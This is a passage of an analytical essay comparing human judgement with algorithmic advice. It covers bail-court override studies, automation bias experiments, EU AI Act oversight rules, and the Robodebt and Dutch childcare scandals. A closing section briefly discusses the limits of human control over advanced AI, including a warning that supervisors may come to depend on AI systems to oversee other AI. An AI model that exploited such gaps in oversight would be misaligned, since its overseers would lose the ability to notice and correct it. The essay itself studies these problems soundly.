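People have given up many skills without much harm. Few office workers can do long division quickly, and few drivers could cross a country using only a paper map. A critic can accept everything in the models and still ask why anyone should preserve a skill that a machine has made unnecessary. The consultancy BCG Henderson Institute replies that calculators and GPS supported human thinking, while generative AI increasingly replaces it. But a calculator also replaces the thinking involved in long division, so people who hold the fourth view can't rely on this difference alone. They have to show that a particular skill is still needed.

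A calculator is almost never wrong, and anyone who doubts its answer can check it on another one. A tool that assesses new AI models is less reliable, and other tools built on the same past cases may make the same mistakes. It is therefore more important for officials to keep the skill of checking an assessment than the skill of producing one. But these are different skills, and an official may be able to spot an option missing from a brief that she could not have written.

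A good enough aid may be worth using even if people lose a skill they still need. Suppose 5% of the flaws in models' safeguards are of a new kind that the reviewer's tool cannot help her find, and after two years of relying on the tool she finds only 55% of these. At her earlier rates, she misses 9.5 ordinary and 2.25 new flaws in every 100 with the tool, but would miss 28.5 and 1.5 if she had never used it. Doing without the tool would be better only if missing a new flaw did more than about 25 times as much harm as missing an ordinary one.

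That is possible for a catastrophic risk but not for most work. The reviewer could also keep the tool and practise without it often enough to maintain her old skill, which would be better than both alternatives if the practice took little time or effort. The fourth view is therefore a stronger argument for regular practice without aids than for giving them up.

### What would settle the argument

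A drop in performance on the day an office takes an AI tool away would be weak evidence that the tool had worn away judgement, because people need time to readjust to working without it. A better study would give the tool to some officials at random, test everyone without it at regular intervals, and then let those who had declined practise for a few weeks. If their skill returned quickly, the loss would matter mainly in emergencies, when there is no time to practise. Recruits have no previous skill to recover, so they should be compared separately with earlier recruits at the same stage of their careers.

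Supporters of the fourth view would also have to show that the loss of skill causes harm. An office could plant mistakes in the AI's advice on practice cases and see whether officials who had lost skill missed more of them. The critics would have a strong case if those officials caught as many mistakes as others did, or if a second, independently built system caught them more reliably than people. They would also gain support if officials used the time they saved to do harder work well. A later section covers the findings of studies of doctors, pilots and users of AI assistants.

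## Do people improve on an algorithm when they overrule it?

An override is a human decision that departs from an aid's recommendation. People who see judgement as practical wisdom expect an experienced official to notice what a formula leaves out, while supporters of formulas expect her to see special circumstances where there are none. Much of the best evidence on overrides comes from American bail courts, where judges receive a risk score for each defendant and can ignore it.

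### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an official overrules it in 20 of them. If the algorithm was wrong in 6 of those 20, she corrects 6 errors and introduces 14, so accuracy falls to 72%. If it was wrong in 12, she corrects 12 and introduces 8, so accuracy rises to 84%. When all mistakes are equally serious, overruling helps only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases.

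An official can lower accuracy by overruling an algorithm and still be better than chance at spotting its errors. Suppose the algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases and she overrules it in 20. If she picked those 20 at random, she would expect to correct 4 errors and end up with 68 right answers. If she corrects 6, she beats chance but gets only 72 right, so she would still do better to leave the algorithm alone. Improving on an algorithm also gets harder as it becomes more accurate. If it is right in 95 cases, an official who overrules 20 can correct at most 5 errors, so she cannot get more than 85 right.

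How sure an official should be before overruling a tool depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous AI model does four times as much harm as delaying a harmless one, the expected harms are equal when the chance of danger is 20% (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). She should therefore overrule a recommendation to release if she thinks the chance is higher than that, and overrule a recommendation to delay only if she is more than 80% sure that the model is harmless. An official who often overrules a tool may be right about the facts but weigh the two harms differently from whoever set the tool's threshold for recommending release.

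### Bail judges against their algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges were supposed to release most defendants before trial while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing, and released 54% of the people it recommended detaining.

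The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, to separate mistakes from differences in strictness. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been had she released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did, but was more lenient, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

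This comparison runs into the selective-labels problem, because the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, and there is no record of what they would have done if released. Researchers cannot simply use the records of released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have had a good reason to treat the two groups differently.

Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Judges therefore saw similar mixes of defendants, but some released many more than others. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate she sees is close to what it would be if the whole group were released. For a range of risk scores, the researchers plotted defendants' misconduct against judges' release rates and extended a line through the points to estimate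 misconduct at 100% release. The method depends on extending the line correctly, but the researchers also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and making the best and worst assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

In the main analysis, the figure was 90%. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though the margin of error runs from about 41% to 97%.

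Angelova and colleagues also estimate that if the judges had released everybody, 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. Since the judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the other 17 would have committed misconduct. That would mean the judges detained the safer defendants, but the 14.7% estimate could be off by about two percentage points in either direction, so the detained group may have been riskier than the released one. The evidence that the judges chose worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that they detained the safer defendants.

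### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The differences between judges are unlikely to be due to luck, because their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise. The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar politics and years of experience. Police work was the only background factor with a clear effect. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

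Angelova and colleagues built one model to imitate the weaker judges' decisions and another to imitate the better judges' decisions, using only the facts available to the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which fits Dawes's earlier report that such models usually outperform the people they imitate. But the better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they used information the algorithm lacked and used it well.

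Most of that information was on paper, since judges generally decided before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were harder on people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither strongly predicted misconduct. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people whose files mentioned an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey about setting bail, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford.

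The two groups also reacted differently when police arrested a released defendant for a serious violent crime before his trial. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges cut their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges hardly changed theirs.

Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, the better judges would have had better results even without being better at telling who was dangerous.

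A court that wanted to leave discretion only to its best judges would struggle to identify them. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rank them reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases per judge. The researchers counted a judge as one of the better ones if her estimated chance of underperforming the algorithm was below 90%, which is a generous standard.

### A trial that favoured the judges

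*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, in a randomly chosen portion of the cases. Their decisions matched its recommendation in 76% of cases with the tool and 70% without it, but were no more accurate with it.

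The researchers counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and releasing someone without bail who then misbehaved. They could not observe needless bail directly, but they could measure how it changed, because random assignment made the two groups of defendants alike on average. The same unknown share of each group would therefore have behaved well if released without bail. Suppose that, of every 100 defendants, 60 go free without bail and behave well when the judge has no advice, and 63 do so when she has it. The advice has then prevented three needless bails, whatever that share is.

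No defendant in the trial had his case decided by the tool alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range for how the tool would have performed, using the best and worst assumptions about people whom it would have released but the judge did not. Even under the assumptions most favourable to the tool, it would have required needless bail more often than the judges did. The same was true of Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, which the researchers gave the same facts. Neither the tool nor Llama 3 was clearly better than the judges at identifying people who would misbehave. The researchers used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method.

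### Why the two studies disagree

The studies reach different results mainly because they treat the algorithm's threshold differently. Angelova and colleagues removed its effect by comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as they stood, and these were stricter than the judges' own decisions. Without advice, the Dane County judges required cash bail in about 25% of cases, while the tool would have required it in about 36%.

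A tool can rank defendants by risk better than a judge and still give worse advice if officials set its threshold badly. Imagine 100 defendants, of whom 20 would misbehave, and a tool that ranks those 20 as the riskiest. If officials set the threshold so that the tool recommends bail for 40 people, 20 of those recommendations are wrong. A judge who requires bail from 20 people and is right about 12 of them makes only 16 errors, because she requires bail from 8 people who would have behaved and releases without bail 8 who would misbehave. If the threshold had picked out only 20 people, the tool would have made no errors.

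The two studies also classified bail differently. In the mid-Atlantic study, the alternative to release was jail, and the researchers counted people who paid bail as released. In Dane County, the researchers there counted cash bail as the harsher decision even if the defendant paid it and went home. The Dane County trial could also test whether judges did better with the algorithm than without it, which the mid-Atlantic study could not do because all the judges in that city had it.

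Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from a Utah trial of the same tool and found that judges were harsher than the tool. They required cash bail from someone the tool would have released in 52.7% of the cases they decided without it and 46.1% of those they decided with it. Utah judges who overruled the tool were usually harsher than it, while Dane County judges were usually more lenient. The direction of overrides therefore depends on local practice, and a high override rate does not by itself show what kind of mistake people are making.

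### Risk is only half of the decision

Imai and colleagues raise a problem for both sides of this comparison. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge does nothing, but she also needs to know what her intervention would change. Two defendants might each have a 40% chance of arrest if released without bail. If cash bail would lower one man's risk to 10% and the other's to 38%, they deserve different treatment despite having the same score.

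Imai and colleagues therefore propose "triage scores", which account for what would happen under each possible decision. For a choice between release and cash bail, they divide defendants into four types. The last column of the table applies the idea to reviewing an AI model.

| Type | Without bail | With cash bail | A comparable AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest | Causes no serious harm whether or not officials delay it |
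| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest | Helps attackers only if it comes out before defenders are ready |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest | Would have helped defenders stop an attack that succeeds during the delay |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest | Makes no difference to attackers, who already have a similar model |

On this view, an override can be sensible even if it looks like a mistake when judged by the risk score. A judge might release a high-risk defendant because bail would not change his behaviour. An official might approve a dangerous model because attackers can already download one like it.

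Triage scores are harder to build than risk scores, and Imai and colleagues have not yet produced one for courts to use. Nobody can observe what the same person would do under each possible decision, so the researchers' estimates depend on knowing everything that influenced the judge. That is plausible in Utah, where judges worked from written files that the researchers could obtain, but it would be hard to claim about a meeting between ministers. Building a triage score also requires a value judgement about how bad it is to require bail from someone who would have behaved anyway.

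### Following advice to avoid blame

A judge may follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had access to a prediction that classed each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants, but did not change how risk was calculated. Albright could therefore estimate the recommendation's effect by comparing the change in bail decisions for these defendants with the change for high-risk ones.

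Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%. Part of this rise may have come from judges who had been ignoring the predictions, because the policy also required judges to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, Albright concluded that the recommendation itself had raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, those just below the high-risk threshold. Judges also became more lenient towards people with minor charges and no risk factors, who were easy to recognise as low risk without an algorithm.

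Albright's explanation is that judges who follow official advice can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure blame, and judges may instead have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted. Under either explanation, the advice changed decisions by changing judges' incentives or preferences, not just their beliefs about defendants.

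Officials who review AI models could face similar pressure. If a released model later causes harm, an official who followed the tool's recommendation to release it has a defence, while one who released it against the tool's recommendation does not. A low override rate might therefore mean either that officials trust the tool or that they are protecting themselves. Whoever sets the tool's threshold for recommending release also has more influence over the decision than the word "recommendation" suggests.

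The effect in Kentucky was larger than researchers have usually found. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override them, and there is little evidence about when this helps. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations faded over time. The Kentucky data cover only 2011 to 2013, so the effect may have faded there later too.

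One study in the review suggests dividing decisions between judges and an algorithm. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in one set of bail cases made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Giving the algorithm only the decisions where such mistakes occurred produced better results than leaving every decision to the judges. When Rambachan simulated giving it every decision, whether the results improved depended on how one weighed misconduct against detention.

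### Overruling outside the courtroom

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two did better alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results largely reflect how well people chose when to accept it.

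People were better at choosing when to overrule the AI if they were good at the task themselves. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One research team used the same design for several tasks, including two in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was four fewer correct answers in every 100 than the AI gave by itself. They identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

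These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of the experiments predate frontier language models, many used simple classifiers, and results varied widely. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers included only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the systems covered are probably weaker than those now in use.

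Combinations of people and AI did better in studies where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Those studies may have differed in other ways too, so dividing the work is worth testing but not yet proven to help. If people improve on AI mainly where they are the better judges, they should overrule it on fewer tasks as it gets better. But averages can hide exceptions, since some bail judges beat their algorithm even though the judges as a group did worse than it.

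### From bail to one-off decisions

Bail is unusually easy to study because the law gives judges a narrow aim and researchers can measure how well they achieve it. In other settings, people may overrule an algorithm to serve an aim that the algorithm leaves out, rather than because they misjudge risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted-payoff problem. When sentencing, judges consider deterrence and just punishment as well as the chance of another crime. Officials who review an AI model likewise have to weigh security against innovation.

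The selective-labels problem is also harder to solve for one-off choices. Bail researchers could learn about detained defendants from similar people whom other judges had released. When a government holds back an AI model, researchers can rarely find a similar model that another official released in similar circumstances. A rival's model may offer a rough comparison, but its safeguards and users will differ.

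Even if officials could see every outcome, they would make too few decisions to show who was good at overruling the tool. Suppose an official is right in 60% of her overrides. She needs to be right in more than 50% to improve on the tool if errors are equally harmful. She would need about 150 overrides to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that she was doing better than 50%. If she overruled the tool in one review out of five, that would mean reviewing about 750 models.

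She also cannot learn from the bail results how far to trust a tool in a new situation. The mid-Atlantic city had tested its algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times, but nobody can test a tool on a kind of AI model that does not exist yet.

Some lessons from bail can still improve how she works. She can record whether she disagrees with the tool's risk estimate or with the threshold for acting on it, because later events can test only the estimate. If she wants to hold back a model the week after somebody used a different model in an attack, she should ask whether that attack is evidence about the one she is considering.

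## Can officials supervise the advice they are given?

Judges in bail courts see a defendant's file as well as a risk score, and they make each decision themselves. Many officials now have the narrower task of approving a system's assessment or recommendation before it takes effect. Governments rely on these officials to catch the system's mistakes, and assume that they are able to.

### Following a machine into error

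Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on an aid's wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose a reviewer uses an AI tool to summarise a developer's 200-page safety report. She makes an error of commission if the summary wrongly states that the model's safeguards passed a test and she approves the release with the failed result in front of her. She makes an error of omission if page 140 records that the safeguards fail in Polish and she misses this because the summary left it out.

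In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was usually right, but the students without it did better. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

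In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such errors to how people divide their limited attention. When an aid works well, its user checks it less and turns to her other tasks. Because the aid is seldom mistaken, nothing goes wrong, and she checks it even less. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in both experts and novices, especially when several tasks competed for their attention, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented it. In some studies, people looked at the information that showed the aid was wrong and followed the aid anyway, so a record that an official opened a file is poor evidence that she thought about it.

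Better aids can make this worse, as Bainbridge's argument about reliable automation suggests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Checking less can still be sensible. If a tool is wrong once in 100 recommendations and each check takes ten minutes, an official spends nearly 17 hours finding one mistake. That time is well spent if the tool missed a route to an attack on hospitals, but not if it misspelt a name. The psychologist Neville Moray argued that people should be called complacent only if they check less often than the likelihood and seriousness of mistakes warrant. Officials who review new AI models can seldom work out how often they should check.

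### Trusting a machine too little

People also reject good advice from machines. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to stake a reward on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion.

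Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the opposite in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. They asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice and let them revise their answers. Somebody who first guesses 60 kg, receives advice of 80 kg and settles on 70 kg has moved halfway towards the advice. People moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

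The difference probably comes from whether people had seen the algorithm fail and whose judgement they were comparing it with. Logg's participants had not seen it fail. They preferred it less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's, and when they had experience of forecasting. In one experiment, national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than members of the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

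Algorithm appreciation is not a mistake when the algorithm is the better source. It becomes automation bias when people stop noticing evidence against the advice. This is most likely when the aid has been right for a long time, the user is busy, and checking its advice takes a lot of work. Algorithm aversion is more likely after a conspicuous failure, or when the user considers herself the expert. One official could show both with the same tool, approving all its recommendations for a year and then ignoring them for a month after an embarrassing error, even though its accuracy had not changed.

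Either mistake can kill people. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected correct output from their combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested how well future army officers handle advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point took part in an exercise in identifying aircraft. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same exercise in 2022. All 702 were 25 or younger and had attended university.

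Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and parts of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right.

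Apart from the practice scores, the table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could still see enough to work out the answer themselves.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong, adjusted for background | 8.3% | 18.2% |
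| Kept their answer when the AI was right, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as members of the public to make a mistake by following the AI. But the public had done barely better than a coin toss in practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to defer to an adviser. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and lessons about AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the public took the test three years before they did, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

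The last row is doubtful evidence of algorithm aversion, because the count seems to include everyone who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. About half the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless treat the row as aversion and conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The experiment is much more informative about automation bias than about aversion, and it covers only errors of commission, because participants never had a chance to notice a problem that the adviser had failed to raise.

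Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to members of the public, and whether the adviser was human or AI hardly affected the cadets. Relying on the description did not help the cadets in this experiment, because advisers with either label were equally likely to be wrong, although paying attention to testing is a good habit. An official who trusts a tool because its supplier calls it thoroughly tested is in a similar position. She also needs to know what the supplier tested it on and how often it failed.

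Other research suggests that the problem extends well beyond identifying aircraft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. The size and duration of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. In one randomised experiment, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably.

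Bengio and colleagues also describe a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. The opinions in their text shifted towards the chatbot's suggestions, and so did their own opinions. This influence is harder to supervise than a misidentified aircraft, because an official who has absorbed a tool's suggestions about what matters will not see an error to correct. Bengio and colleagues caution that there is little long-term evidence and that the right remedy depends on the setting.

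### What Article 14 requires

European Union law already requires human supervisors to know about automation bias. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of an online guide to the act, sets out the rules on human oversight.

Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must also supply the systems in a way that enables overseers to understand what a system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output. How much oversight is required depends on the risk, how independently the system acts and where it is used.

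The wording calls for making people aware of the bias, which is easier than freeing them from it. A developer could do this by putting a warning in the manual. But the warning might lead people to reject more advice without getting better at choosing which advice to reject, much as Friedman's two-minute explanation mostly made officials more cautious.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate. If each person would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both would confirm only 9% of them. If the second person sees the first one's answer and goes along with it, they would still confirm about 30%,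 so the second check adds little unless it is separate.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Systems already in use by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that installs an eligibility system in early 2027 could therefore use it for more than three years before Article 14 applied. The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now must take measures to support their learning.

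Much policy advice may fall outside Article 14. An assistant that drafts options for a minister does not obviously belong to any of the listed high-risk uses, even if it greatly influences the decision.

### Green's objection

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that rules like these depend on an ability people mostly lack. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, a rule an agency can satisfy by adding a person who signs everything. Others stressed that officials must keep their discretion. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, which usually meant that people should be able to understand the system, disagree with it and consider other information.

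Green finds little evidence that any of these conditions leads to better decisions. People who are free to disagree with an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of its output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People who try to consider everything still give extra weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they actually were.

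Green thinks such rules can be worse than useless, because they make a bad system look safe enough to adopt. When the system harms someone, managers and suppliers can blame the junior official who approved the decision, even though she had no say in buying it. He thinks that if officials often have to overrule an algorithm, the government should improve it or stop using it.

Green's argument sometimes goes further than his evidence supports. Much of that evidence concerns averages, which can hide good supervisors, as they did among the bail judges. He himself cites a child welfare office whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The cadets' results are also evidence against the idea that everyone is equally easy to mislead, though they do not show that training would keep an overworked benefits officer from being misled.

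Defenders of Article 14 can add that human oversight is only one of the act's safeguards. The act also sets requirements for data, accuracy and risk management, and Article 14 gives the overseer particular responsibility for the risks that remain. It makes developers provide the means to interpret and stop a system, which even a skilled supervisor needs. A person can also hear an appeal and answer for the result. These are good reasons to keep the rules, but they do not justify assuming that the overseer will catch errors. Green would keep human oversight too, but he wants agencies to show in writing that a system suits its purpose and that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

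Planted errors can help to reveal lost skill, and they could also supply some of that evidence. Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of planted errors and wrongly rejects 10% of sound recommendations. If the real system makes 10 errors in 1,000 recommendations, she would catch about 6 and reject 99 sound ones. Letting her reverse the system's decisions would do more good than harm only if a missed error were over 16 times as bad as a needless reversal. If she instead referred the cases she doubted to a colleague, the agency would have to re-examine 105 cases rather than 1,000. These figures may overstate how well she would do in ordinary work, because people look harder when they expect to find errors.

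### Robodebt

Some failures that look like misplaced trust in computers began with decisions that no one supervising individual cases could have corrected. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments. The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. Where the two did not match and people supplied no further details, it divided the yearly income evenly across the year's fortnights.

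Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, so the averages could show debts that people did not owe. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost his job and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Averaging would treat him as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, and the agency would demand money back for the months in which he had earned nothing. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

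The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Part of the harm came from treating the system's output as proof. Officials had previously investigated mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, the agency left recipients to disprove debts, sometimes with payslips several years old, and the system could raise debts without an official examining the case. Automation also let the agency pursue far more people than its staff could have investigated.

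Yet an official who checked the sums would have found them correct. The fault lay in the rule, and people in government knew about it before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The proposal still went to the cabinet with an assurance that it needed no new legislation. The commission found that the minister responsible, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averages could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings but continued the scheme for more than two years.

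Warning officials about automation bias would have done little about any of this. The commission's proposals were closer to Green's. They included giving people a clear way to challenge automated decisions and letting independent experts examine the rules behind them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. A risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with high scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether applicants had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International later reported that these officials received no explanation of the scores. They could hardly have judged whether a score was justified,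 and a high one gave them reason to look for fraud.

What happened next resulted from the authority's strict reading of the law, not from the model. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the whole benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could not document a payment of €200 might have to return all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. The authority's officials also decided, without needing an algorithm, to stop payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

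In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts. There had been clear warnings. In 2017 a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of the same group that year. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

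The all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even if the model had been perfectly fair, though a different set of them. Under a proportionate rule, the biased model would still have discriminated, but a family with €200 in missing receipts would have owed roughly that amount. Better supervision of the scores could have reduced the discrimination, but only ministers, parliament or the courts could have removed the rule, and for years they chose to keep it.

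### Pledges to keep humans in control

In November 2026, several leaders promised that people would stay in charge of AI. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work.

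Ten days after Bessent's announcement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims for an international agreement. One is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

Being involved in a decision takes very little skill. Kahn and colleagues report that one American army unit, using an AI system, needed only 20 people to find targets at a level that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An officer who has to approve or refuse 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. She is involved in every decision, but she can refuse the wrong recommendations only if she has other information, knows what a mistake looks like and has practised saying no. If her superiors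 count each refusal as a delay, she will learn not to refuse.

Burnham's aim is more demanding, since someone has to notice that a system is going wrong when it may give no sign of it. That partly depends on tools that do not exist yet. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. In a letter to Burnham, partly reproduced in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the institute warned that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models. Supervisors may have to rely on other AI systems to understand these models, and could then show automation bias towards those systems.

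Stepping in also takes authority and nerve. Whoever halts a useful system on incomplete evidence will take the blame if it was working properly. Human control is also no protection when the people in control want the system to continue. The lawyers who saw what was wrong with Robodebt lacked the authority to stop it, and the ministers who could have stopped it at any time let it continue.

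## Do people lose skill when an aid becomes routine?

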